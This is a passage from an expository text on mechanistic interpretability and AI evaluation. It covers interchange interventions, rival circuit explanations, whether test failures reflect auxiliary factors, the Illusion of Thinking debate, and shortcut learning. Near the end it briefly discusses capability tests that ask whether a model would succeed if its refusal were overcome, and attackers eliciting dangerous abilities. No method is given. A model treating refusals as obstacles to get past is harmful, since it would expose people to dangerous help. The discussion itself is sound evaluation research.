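Researchers usually make these changes by copying activations from one run of the network into another, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. They run the network on a "source" input and record the activations of one group of units. Then they run it on a "base" input, replace that group's activations with the recorded ones, and let the network finish. The output should match what the algorithm gives for the base input when the corresponding variable is set to the value it has for the source input.

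*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network adds *x* and *y* first, then adds *z* to this intermediate sum. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses 1, 3, 5 (total 9) as the base input and 4, 5, 6 (total 15) as the source. Transplanting the source's intermediate sum, 4 + 5 = 9, into the base computation makes the algorithm output 9 + 5 = 14.

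Suppose researchers think a certain group of units holds the intermediate sum. If they transplant its activations, an output of 14 supports the hypothesis and an output of 12 refutes it.

| What the transplanted units hold | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 2, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 14 | 12 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| *x* alone | 12 | 10 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 | 9 |

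The first source cannot show whether the units hold *y* + *z* or only *x*, because both predict 12. The second can, because the two possibilities predict different outputs. But a few successful swaps are not enough to show that the network runs the algorithm. If each number runs from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ways to pair a base with a source, so researchers usually test a sample. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

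An output of 14 rules out the possibility that a probe could read *x* + *y* from the units but the network doesn't use them. But it doesn't prove that the units hold a sum. A network might keep *x* and *y* in separate units and add all three numbers in its last step, and it would still output 14 if researchers transplanted both units. Transplanting only the unit for *x* would reveal the difference, since the output would change to 12. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore distinguishes five states that GPT-2 might be in when it adds three numbers. It may have added none of them yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three. The paper compares these possibilities with the network layer by layer.

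### Values spread over many units

Trained networks tend to spread information over many units, so a variable may not have its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two units that store two yes-or-no values on axes tilted by 20 degrees. If the values are 1 and 0, the activations are 0.94 and −0.34. Each activation depends on both values, so transplanting one unit's activation transfers a mixture of the two. Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees gives each value its own coordinate, and researchers can then transplant one value without changing the other.

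Nobody knows in advance which rotation suits a trained network, so a method called distributed alignment search learns one by adjusting the rotation until swaps in the new coordinates have the effects the algorithm predicts.

Researchers tried to match an algorithm to a trained network on a task that psychologists have given to infants and animals. The network sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Two circles and two squares get a "yes", while two circles followed by a square and a triangle get a "no". An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of units in the network until they rotated the axes of its activation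 space.

### Many explanations that pass the tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these identify a single explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute "one or the other, but not both".

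Even this function has many algorithms. One checks that at least one input is on and that the inputs are not both on. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and accepts either.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They tried every part of the network on its own and kept the parts that still gave the right answers. For each one, they then counted the ways to label its units with logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the units' activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations.
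- **Algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and tried every group of units as the location of each intermediate step, using transplanted values as the test. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. None of the networks had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% did in the algorithm-first search. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four functions.

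The figure of 45,543 is less worrying than it looks, because the circuit-first search did not test its candidates by transplanting values. The 159 matches did pass that test. But Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, so they would count two for an adder with a spare copy of its table, even if everyone agreed on how it adds. The more serious result is that two different algorithms passed the transplant test.

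The three-number adder shows one way this can happen. Suppose the network keeps *x*, *y* and *z* in separate units and adds them all in its last step. Transplanting the units for *x* and *y* together gives 14, as if the network computed *x* + *y* first, while transplanting those for *y* and *z* together gives 12, as if it computed *y* + *z* first. Both algorithms pass every test of their intermediate sums, but the network computes neither sum. Researchers would discover this only by testing a third algorithm, which keeps the three numbers separate.

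*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), one of several studies that year of larger models, proves that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same behaviour. A network's output depends on the sum of many small contributions, and many different sets of contributions have nearly the same sum. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences between these sums don't change the output.

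It is less clear whether the alternative circuits in real models are versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but the same function in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how to analyse a model and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so they may be a bigger problem for explaining some behaviours than others.

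### A mapping that can fit anything

A rotation was enough for the task with two pairs of objects, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the mapping to be so simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. Some mapping will then perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

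- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions matter most. Because every input leaves a distinct pattern of activations, a complicated enough mapping can recover the whole input from any layer. Because every output is reachable, the mapping can also turn the result of any swap into activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. For the three-number adder, such a mapping could recognise the runs for 1, 3, 5 and 4, 5, 6 and supply activations that lead to 14. A different mapping could supply activations that lead to 12, which would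 support the rival algorithm. In both cases the mapping does the calculation that researchers then attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether researchers could find such mappings in practice. They gave Pythia models sentences like the one about John and Mary at the shop, which the models had to complete with the name that occurs only once. The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. They compared three kinds of mapping. The simplest used individual units, the next used rotations of the axes, and the most complicated was itself a neural network with reversible steps.

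With the most complicated kind of mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also matched the two smallest trained models, which could not do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer mapping worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to do the task only after about 3,000 steps. Rotations became more accurate roughly in line with the model's performance.

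In practice, the mappings did not fit every candidate algorithm. On the task with two pairs of objects, one candidate copied the first object to an intermediate variable and worked out the answer from there. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the mapping they trained. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists but does not guarantee that anyone can find it.

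### Putnam, Searle and Chalmers on implementation

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades earlier, which Geiger, Harding and Icard trace to Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992). Both attacked the idea that a physical system runs a program whenever some mapping pairs the system's states with the program's. That condition is too easy to meet. A stone warming in the sun passes through a series of states. If someone labeled three of them "write 5", "carry 1" and "write 8", the stone would count as running a program that adds 47 and 38.

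David Chalmers replied that a system running a program must have a separate part for each component of the program's state, and the causal relations between those parts must mirror the program. It is not enough for the system to pass through a suitable series of states. The stone does not qualify because no part of it holds the carry, so there is nothing one could change from 1 to 0 to make the answer 75 instead of 85. Causal abstraction also requires separate parts with matching causal relations.

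Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger argument of this kind, because it works against definitions that include Chalmers's demand. But the theorem covers fewer systems. It doesn't apply to a stone, which neither solves the task nor keeps a record of its input, so it doesn't revive the claim that everything runs every program. It does imply that a network that can add runs every algorithm for addition that it has room for, which is a problem for anyone trying to find out which one it uses.

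Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this conclusion for a minimal sense of "implement". Someone who has the mapping can control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, however strange the mapping is. But they deny that every such implementation explains what the network does, and they look for further requirements.

### Which mappings to allow

One option is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. The usual justification is that later layers can easily use information that a simple mapping can extract. Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not apply under this rule, but the rule may exclude some real variables. Researchers have trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, which no rotation can separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a large language model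 when they wrote, so the rule may exclude few real variables in practice.

Simple mappings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They then add a unit that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A mapping can still treat the line halfway between this unit and the direction for number as a single feature.

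Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gender unit reads −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The direction for number reads −0.5 for a singular subject, and the model outputs "are" whenever this reading is positive. Transplanting the combined feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises both readings by 1. The number reading becomes +0.5, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The swap makes the model appear to choose the verb by gender, which it never does. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found such features in real models, in both verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

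A second safeguard is to test the mapping on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained their complicated mapping on one set of names and tested it on another. Its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat generalisation as central. If a child solves the task with two pairs of objects by comparing the objects within each pair, the same algorithm should work for arrows as well as shapes. They cite evidence that variables found with linear mappings help predict how well language models will do on altered versions of a task, such as one that gives prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

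The new inputs have to separate factors that coincided in the old ones. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, describes a system with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. An account that treats the other input as the cause passes every test until the two inputs differ. Similarly, new nouns might not expose the false link between gender and verbs, because the gender unit would respond to them correctly too. A better test is to change only the gender unit, which leaves the verb unchanged. In a real model, however, researchers may not know which two directions a mapping has combined, and *Parasite Features* acknowledges that it is hard to define when two directions operate independently.

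Researchers could also prefer the simplest account that passes. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would help much in choosing between explanations, since many of theirs were about equally simple, and one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject a candidate. Sutter and colleagues add that there is no principled way to weigh a mapping's complexity against its accuracy, and that researchers never resolved the same question about probes.

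Simplicity is more useful when the differences are large, provided researchers count the complexity of the mapping as well as that of the algorithm. A two-step algorithm that needs an eight-layer network to connect it to the model is not a simple explanation. A sensible check is to repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the algorithm fits the copy equally well, its fit to the original is weak evidence of what the model learned. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, rotations would have passed this check, but the eight-layer mapping would have failed.

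Preferring simpler algorithms also gives us a standard for what counts as a mistake, which the function the network computes cannot provide. Suppose a simple algorithm predicts the results of 97% of swaps, and a more complicated one, with a list of exceptions, predicts them all. On Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, the network can misrepresent its input only relative to the simple algorithm, which is a reason to accept slightly less accuracy.

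### Several true descriptions of one network

The remaining option is to accept that a network can run more than one algorithm. This is clearly right when the algorithms describe the same process at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats an interpretation of a circuit as an abstraction of it, so every circuit is a trivial but useless interpretation of itself. A less detailed description, such as the one that covers both the clock and the pizza procedures, can be just as true.

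Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by keeping the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed, so differences in detail cannot account for all of their results. They mention a more permissive view, that explanations need only predict and control a network's behaviour. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make the same predictions.

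That comparison works only if the rival accounts make the same predictions for every possible test. In the three-number adder, the two accounts predict the same answer to every sum and the same results for the swaps that each was designed to explain, but they differ on what happens when someone transplants *x* alone. The account that starts with *x* + *y* does not represent *x* separately after forming the sum, so it cannot predict that the output will change to 12. A third account, which keeps the three numbers apart, predicts this change and also explains why the other two passed the earlier tests. When two algorithms fit a network equally well, it is worth looking for a more detailed one that explains why both fit before concluding that there is no fact about which one the network runs.

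## When failure on a test does not show lack of competence

Claims about what a network cannot do usually rest on its wrong answers, not on experiments with its activations. The argument from wrong answers to a missing ability has a premise that is easy to overlook:

1. A system with the competence would pass the test unless something else made it fail.
2. The system failed the test.
3. Nothing else made it fail.
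4. So the system lacks the competence.

The third premise is false if an auxiliary factor caused the failure. An auxiliary factor is something that causes failure on a test but is not part of the competence being tested, such as nerves in a mathematics exam.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious form of the argument. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, the tutor should suspect that the student memorised answers. The bad results don't prove that the student can't do arithmetic, and they lower the tutor's confidence only if no equally good explanation of them is consistent with the student having the ability.

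Failing a test is weaker evidence that a system lacks an ability if systems with the ability often fail too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has the ability before the test, and that systems without it fail 95% of the time. If competent systems fail 10% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 10% (10 ÷ (10 + 95)). If an awkward format makes competent systems fail 80% of the time, a failure lowers it only to about 46% (80 ÷ (80 + 95)).

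Many language models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception, because a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. This can't fully explain every model's errors, because GPT-4 spelled almost every word correctly in McCoy and colleagues' test. It therefore had the information about letters but did not always use it when counting.

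### Making comparisons fair

Psychologists look for auxiliary factors when they test infants and chimpanzees. Firestone argues for doing the same with machines and describes three ways to do it, with examples mostly from networks that classify images.

Researchers can give the machine a human limitation. Changes too small for people to see can make a network classify an orange as a power drill. This may not reflect a deep difference between human and machine vision, because the eye blurs images and some of these changes are too small to alter a single bit on an ordinary display. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that still fooled them. To make the networks classify a cat as a dog, the changes had to add doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

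Researchers can also test people under a machine's limitation. Some networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would describe the same pattern as bars and swirls, but the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague had people choose among labels from that list, people agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

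Sometimes a fair test needs different materials for each kind of participant, just as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money. Shimon Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a certain size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually, but the researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing a network, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

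These experiments undermine particular arguments that people and networks see in deeply different ways, but they don't show that the two see alike. A person can choose "crossword puzzle" as the best of several bad labels without seeing a crossword, and the need for different patches suggests that people and networks rely on different features.

One difference between people and networks remained after Firestone's checks. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Limits of human eyesight could not explain the gap, since people did better. Both groups chose between the same two answers, and the pictures did not obviously favour people. Even ducklings can learn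 similar tasks. Firestone concludes that these networks lacked the competence, though he allows that another test might still reveal it. His conclusion applies only to networks of that design.

### Defining competence without knowledge

Firestone defines competence as what a system knows, and a sceptic might object that the word already treats a machine as a person. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) avoids this problem by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success on a task under fair testing conditions. It defines performance as how closely the system's behaviour matches that standard.

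Fair conditions are those in which no auxiliary factor impedes the mechanisms behind the competence. Millière and Rathkopf wrote "ideal conditions" in an earlier draft, but "fair" excludes conditions in which a system succeeds by luck, for example because the right answers happen to be common tokens.

This definition would be empty if someone defending a system's competence could call any cause of failure auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require an auxiliary task demand to lower performance and to be conceptually separate from the ability in question. They also suggest a causal criterion, which counts a failure as auxiliary if it arises outside the parts and operations that produce the system's successes. Researchers can apply this criterion only if they know something about how the system succeeds.

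They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models:

- **Task demands** are extra things a test requires, such as understanding an unusual question.
- **Limits on computation at test time** restrict how much processing a model can do before it answers.
- **Mechanistic interference** occurs when one process inside a model disrupts another that would have given the right answer.

A student who can solve a problem on paper but not in her head is held back by a limit on computation. Language models likewise do better on many problems when they write intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf also tested an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. They gave it a sentence to complete about someone who put glow sticks in jars "but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model's more likely completion was "jars" with few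 repetitions and "glow sticks" with more. The weights and the question were the same each time, so the mistake with few repetitions did not show that the model could not solve the problem.

Their example of interference is the network for modular addition, whose memorised answers held back a general procedure for part of its training. A critic could say that a procedure so easily disrupted is a fragile competence. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can isolate the procedure from whatever interferes with it. This reply works well for modular addition, where Nanda and colleagues separated the procedure from the memorised answers. It would not work for the imaginary network that decides how to pronounce "c", because one sum produces both its right answers and its mistakes.

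### Asking for a judgement or comparing probabilities

Researchers commonly test whether a language model can recognise a grammatical sentence in one of two ways. They can show it "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" and ask which is better, or they can compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. Asking the model adds a demand, because it has to interpret the question and answer "1" or "2".

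Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared the two methods on 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Comparing probabilities generally gave better results. They measured the difference between the methods as

demand gap = log odds of success on the easier format − log odds on the harder one

where the log odds are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) for an accuracy of *p*. With invented figures, a small model that scores 90% and 60% has a gap of 1.8, and a large one that scores 95% and 85% has a gap of 1.2. Hu and Frank found that the gap tended to shrink as models grew, although it stayed fairly flat in two of the five model families. A hard format may thus make an ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain size when smaller models already had some of it.

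They found a similar pattern when they compared free answers with a choice between fixed ones. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The model either wrote the coat's price or chose between the right answer, $1.50, and a tempting wrong one. This comparison is weaker evidence of a hidden ability, because guessing alone could produce the gap. A model that understood nothing would score about 50% by choosing at random and almost zero by writing an answer. The grammar test avoids this problem, since chance is 50% with both methods.

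### Nested sentences

Both sides in a dispute about centre-embedding compared probabilities, but they gave the models different amounts of preparation. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, used sentences such as these:

- The keys that the man holds are ...
- The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ...

The researchers tested whether a model gave a higher probability to the correct form of each verb. Four versions of GPT-2 made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds", in the short sentence. When the researchers added three words, such as "near the cabinet", the models fell below chance in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". A score below chance means that a model consistently gave the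 wrong verb a higher probability, so it was not just guessing. The models did better on the outer verb, though it is further from its subject. People also find the inner verb harder, but in an earlier study they scored above chance.

The people in that study had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received no preparation. Andrew Lampinen therefore put several example sentences before each test item and gave the task to Chinchilla, a larger model. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Chinchilla then did better than people even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people, even after training, seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures.

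Lampinen changed both the model and the preparation, so size might explain the improvement. But GPT-3, far larger than GPT-2, had also failed to exceed chance in the hard condition when it received no examples, so the examples probably mattered. It is harder to say whether they showed Chinchilla what the task was or helped it work out the structure, and the same doubt applies to the training that people received. The comparison at least shows that the original contrast between people and models was unfair. Millière and Rathkopf report that current models can match people's judgements about which sentences are acceptable.

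### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Most people say that if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3 did better overall on such problems than 57 undergraduates. Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 did poorly on most types of problem when the problems used an invented alphabet and larger steps between letters.

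Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test using alphabets with 2 to 20 letters moved or with symbols in place of letters. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger. On the most complicated problems, people and models all did badly, with people getting 26.0% right and GPT-4 19.5%.

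*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) attributed language models' failures on letter-string analogies with a reordered alphabet to difficulty with counting. Suppose the alphabet begins "x y l k w b f z t n" and the example moves the last letter of a string two places forward. Changing "k w b f" in the same way requires finding "f" and counting two places to "t". People can look at the alphabet while they count, but language models of the time counted badly. Webb and colleagues therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code, which it used to find the positions of letters.

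With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one place and 30 of 60 with steps of two, about as well as people. Without code, it did significantly worse. Its results were nearly the same on a set of problems in a new alphabet, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

The two versions also differed in more than the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning, so the improvement might have come partly from extra computation. The errors are better evidence for their explanation. On ten problems of one type with steps of two, GPT-4 judged the size of the step without running code in nine and got all nine wrong. It used code to find the step in the tenth and got it right.

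The counting explanation does not easily account for two of Lewis and Mitchell's results. First, the models were generally good at naming the letter before or after a given one in the shuffled alphabets, so they could do the basic look-up, though doing several look-ups within one answer could still be harder. Second, Lewis and Mitchell used grids of digits with a pattern to complete. When they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's did not fall. This task needs no invented alphabet, and GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions of a simple grid. Someone defending the models' competence would need another auxiliary factor, perhaps that a system trained to continue text has difficulty filling a gap in the middle.

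The defence should therefore proceed case by case. Difficulty with counting may explain some failures with shuffled alphabets, but that does not show that GPT-4 had a general competence for analogy. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether success on such tasks reflects general relational reasoning or learned statistical patterns.

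### The Illusion of Thinking

Auxiliary factors became the subject of a much more public argument in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes

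2ⁿ − 1 moves

which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then collapsed to zero. Near the collapse, the models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure did not help much.

A reply by Alex Lawsen, who listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author, made two main objections. First, the models had to print every move, so long solutions could exceed their output limits. Second, some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people have to share a boat under certain rules, had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, so failing those puzzles does not show a lack of ability.

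The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but it doesn't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The objection about output length is weaker. If each move takes ten tokens, the solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, well under the 64,000-token limit. A list of moves would exceed the limit only with 13 or more disks, but accuracy had already collapsed by ten.

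Occasional mistakes could explain more of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. A model could know the procedure but carry out each move correctly only 99% or 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | No mistakes at 99% | No mistakes at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A steady rate of slips thus makes complete solutions much rarer as puzzles get longer. Slips also explain why supplying the procedure made little difference, since the model may have known it already. They don't explain why the models used fewer tokens on harder puzzles, or why one failed an 11-move crossing.

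Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they did well. This is good evidence that they knew the procedure, though programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks. It is not evidence that they could carry out the procedure themselves, so the two sides were partly talking about different competences.

Later tests supported each side on one puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that reasoning models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks when they worked through it in stages, so output limits were not the only problem. But the models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. These crossings are easier than their size suggests, because they need a boat that holds at least four, which lets one pair ferry the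 others across one pair at a time.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They told a small language model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The result shows that a system built from language models can solve long puzzles. But the software around the model divided up the task and removed mistakes, so the whole system had an ability that the model alone may have lacked.

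The models in the Apple study are long out of date. OpenAI's model solved an open mathematical problem in May 2026, which shows that the puzzle results are no guide to what current models can achieve by reasoning. A mathematical proof is not evidence on the narrower question of whether a current model can write out a thousand moves unaided without a mistake.

### Revealing a competence or creating one

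Example sentences, code and voting all turned failure into success, but only some of them revealed competence the model already had. A fair aid must remove an obstacle without supplying the competence, as extra memory does for Miller and Chomsky's device that stores the whole grammar.

Tools are the simplest case, because an observer can see what they contribute. A model that uses a calculator to add 47 and 38 shows that it can recognise when to add, but not that it can add by itself. Similarly, when code finds the positions of letters, the model must still discover the rule behind an analogy. In the example that Webb and colleagues print, GPT-4 also used code to apply the rule, but it had worked out the rule and written the code itself. The test is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 can find the rule than that it can apply it.

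Examples in a prompt are harder to judge because they can give the model information even though they do not change its weights. If a model sees three two-digit sums and then gets the other 9,997 right, the examples cannot have supplied the answers, so the model must already have had most of the ability. But needing only a few examples does not always prove this. In Evans's language, 19 sentences taught a beginner what all the words meant, because the beginner already knew how to learn from them.

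Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, changes a network's weights. Firestone discusses networks that classified a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant because they relied on texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose textures did not help identify the object, and these networks learned to classify by shape. Firestone says that such networks could have used shape all along but did not need to until their training required it. The experiment shows that networks of this design can learn to use shape, but not that a network trained on ordinary pictures already had that ability.

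Several checks can help show whether training revealed an existing ability or created a new one. Researchers can give the same training to a network with random weights. If that network improves just as quickly, the original network probably contributed little. They can also test the trained model on cases that its new examples did not cover. Finally, they can look for the relevant mechanism before training begins, then disable it and see whether the improvement disappears. This last check gives the most direct evidence but requires a good idea of what the mechanism is. In intermediate cases, a model already has most of the parts of a procedure and training connects them.

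### Would the model succeed if it tried?

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that, roughly, a machine learning model has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They use "tried" in a technical sense and develop a version of this general account for language models.

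The account explains why a single failure can show little about a model's competence. Some models, before they are trained to follow instructions, continue a question with more questions, and this output may not be an attempt at an answer. A better prompt can then reveal a capability the model already had. The account also suggests that a fair comparison between two models may need a different prompt for each, much as Firestone's comparison of people and networks needed different patches.

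The main difficulty is telling when a model is trying. If success were the only evidence of trying, no failure could count against a capability, because a defender could always say that the model hadn't tried. We need independent evidence, such as an answer in the right format, a relevant plan, or activity in a mechanism that researchers have already linked to the task. GPT-4 provided such evidence on the digit grids, where its answers addressed the right problem but about half of them were wrong.

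The account also needs a limit on what counts as getting a model to try. If any amount of fine-tuning is allowed, an untrained network would count as having every capability it could learn. If only prompts are allowed, we may miss an ability that brief training would expose. A narrow limit makes sense for predicting what a model will do for ordinary users, but finding out whether a determined attacker could bring out a dangerous ability requires a wider one.

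Older debates about human abilities raise a last problem. A person with a severe fear of snakes might easily pick one up if he tried, yet be unable to try. A language model that always refuses to explain how to pick a lock may be similar. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it has the capability if it would explain correctly once something overcame the refusal. That is the right answer for a safety test, but it would mislead a locksmith who wanted to know whether the model could help.

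## When success on a test does not show competence

Passing a test is good evidence of competence only if systems that lack the competence would probably fail. The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), an imaginary machine that holds a sensible typed conversation for an hour by looking up every reply. Its programmers have listed all the sensible conversations that fit into an hour. When a judge types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's answer, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block thought the machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and that the only intelligence on display would be the programmers'.

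Nobody could build Block's look-up machine. If the judge chooses among 1,000 sentences at each of 30 turns, the list has to cover 10⁹⁰ sequences, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block was attacking the view that intelligence simply is the ability to reply sensibly, so his argument didn't require a machine that could be built. But the impossibility matters a good deal when testing a real system, because it means that a long and varied conversation rules out pure look-up, much as NETtalk's small capacity ruled out its having stored its dictionary. Such a conversation still doesn't rule out tricks that need less storage and work on the questions a test happens to contain.

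### Shortcuts

Researchers say a network has learned a shortcut when it relies on a clue that correlates with the right answer in its training examples but has little to do with the task.

In 2018, John Zech, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues documented a case of this in neural networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, against 1.2% from the US National Institutes of Health. They scored the networks by how often an X-ray with pneumonia got a higher rating than one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rating the images only by hospital, with no medical knowledge, scores 0.861. The networks could easily do this, since they identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images.

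A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from two hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. To find out why, the researchers varied the pneumonia rates in the training data. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on new images from the training hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose on images from the training hospitals and fell on those from Indiana. Testing on new images from the training hospitals is therefore not enough, because the network can still use the hospital an image came from as a clue to whether it shows pneumonia.

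A more famous example is probably apocryphal. In the story, the army trains a network to spot tanks in photographs, but the network learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. The details vary between versions, and nobody has produced a report of the original experiment.

### Defining a concept and using it

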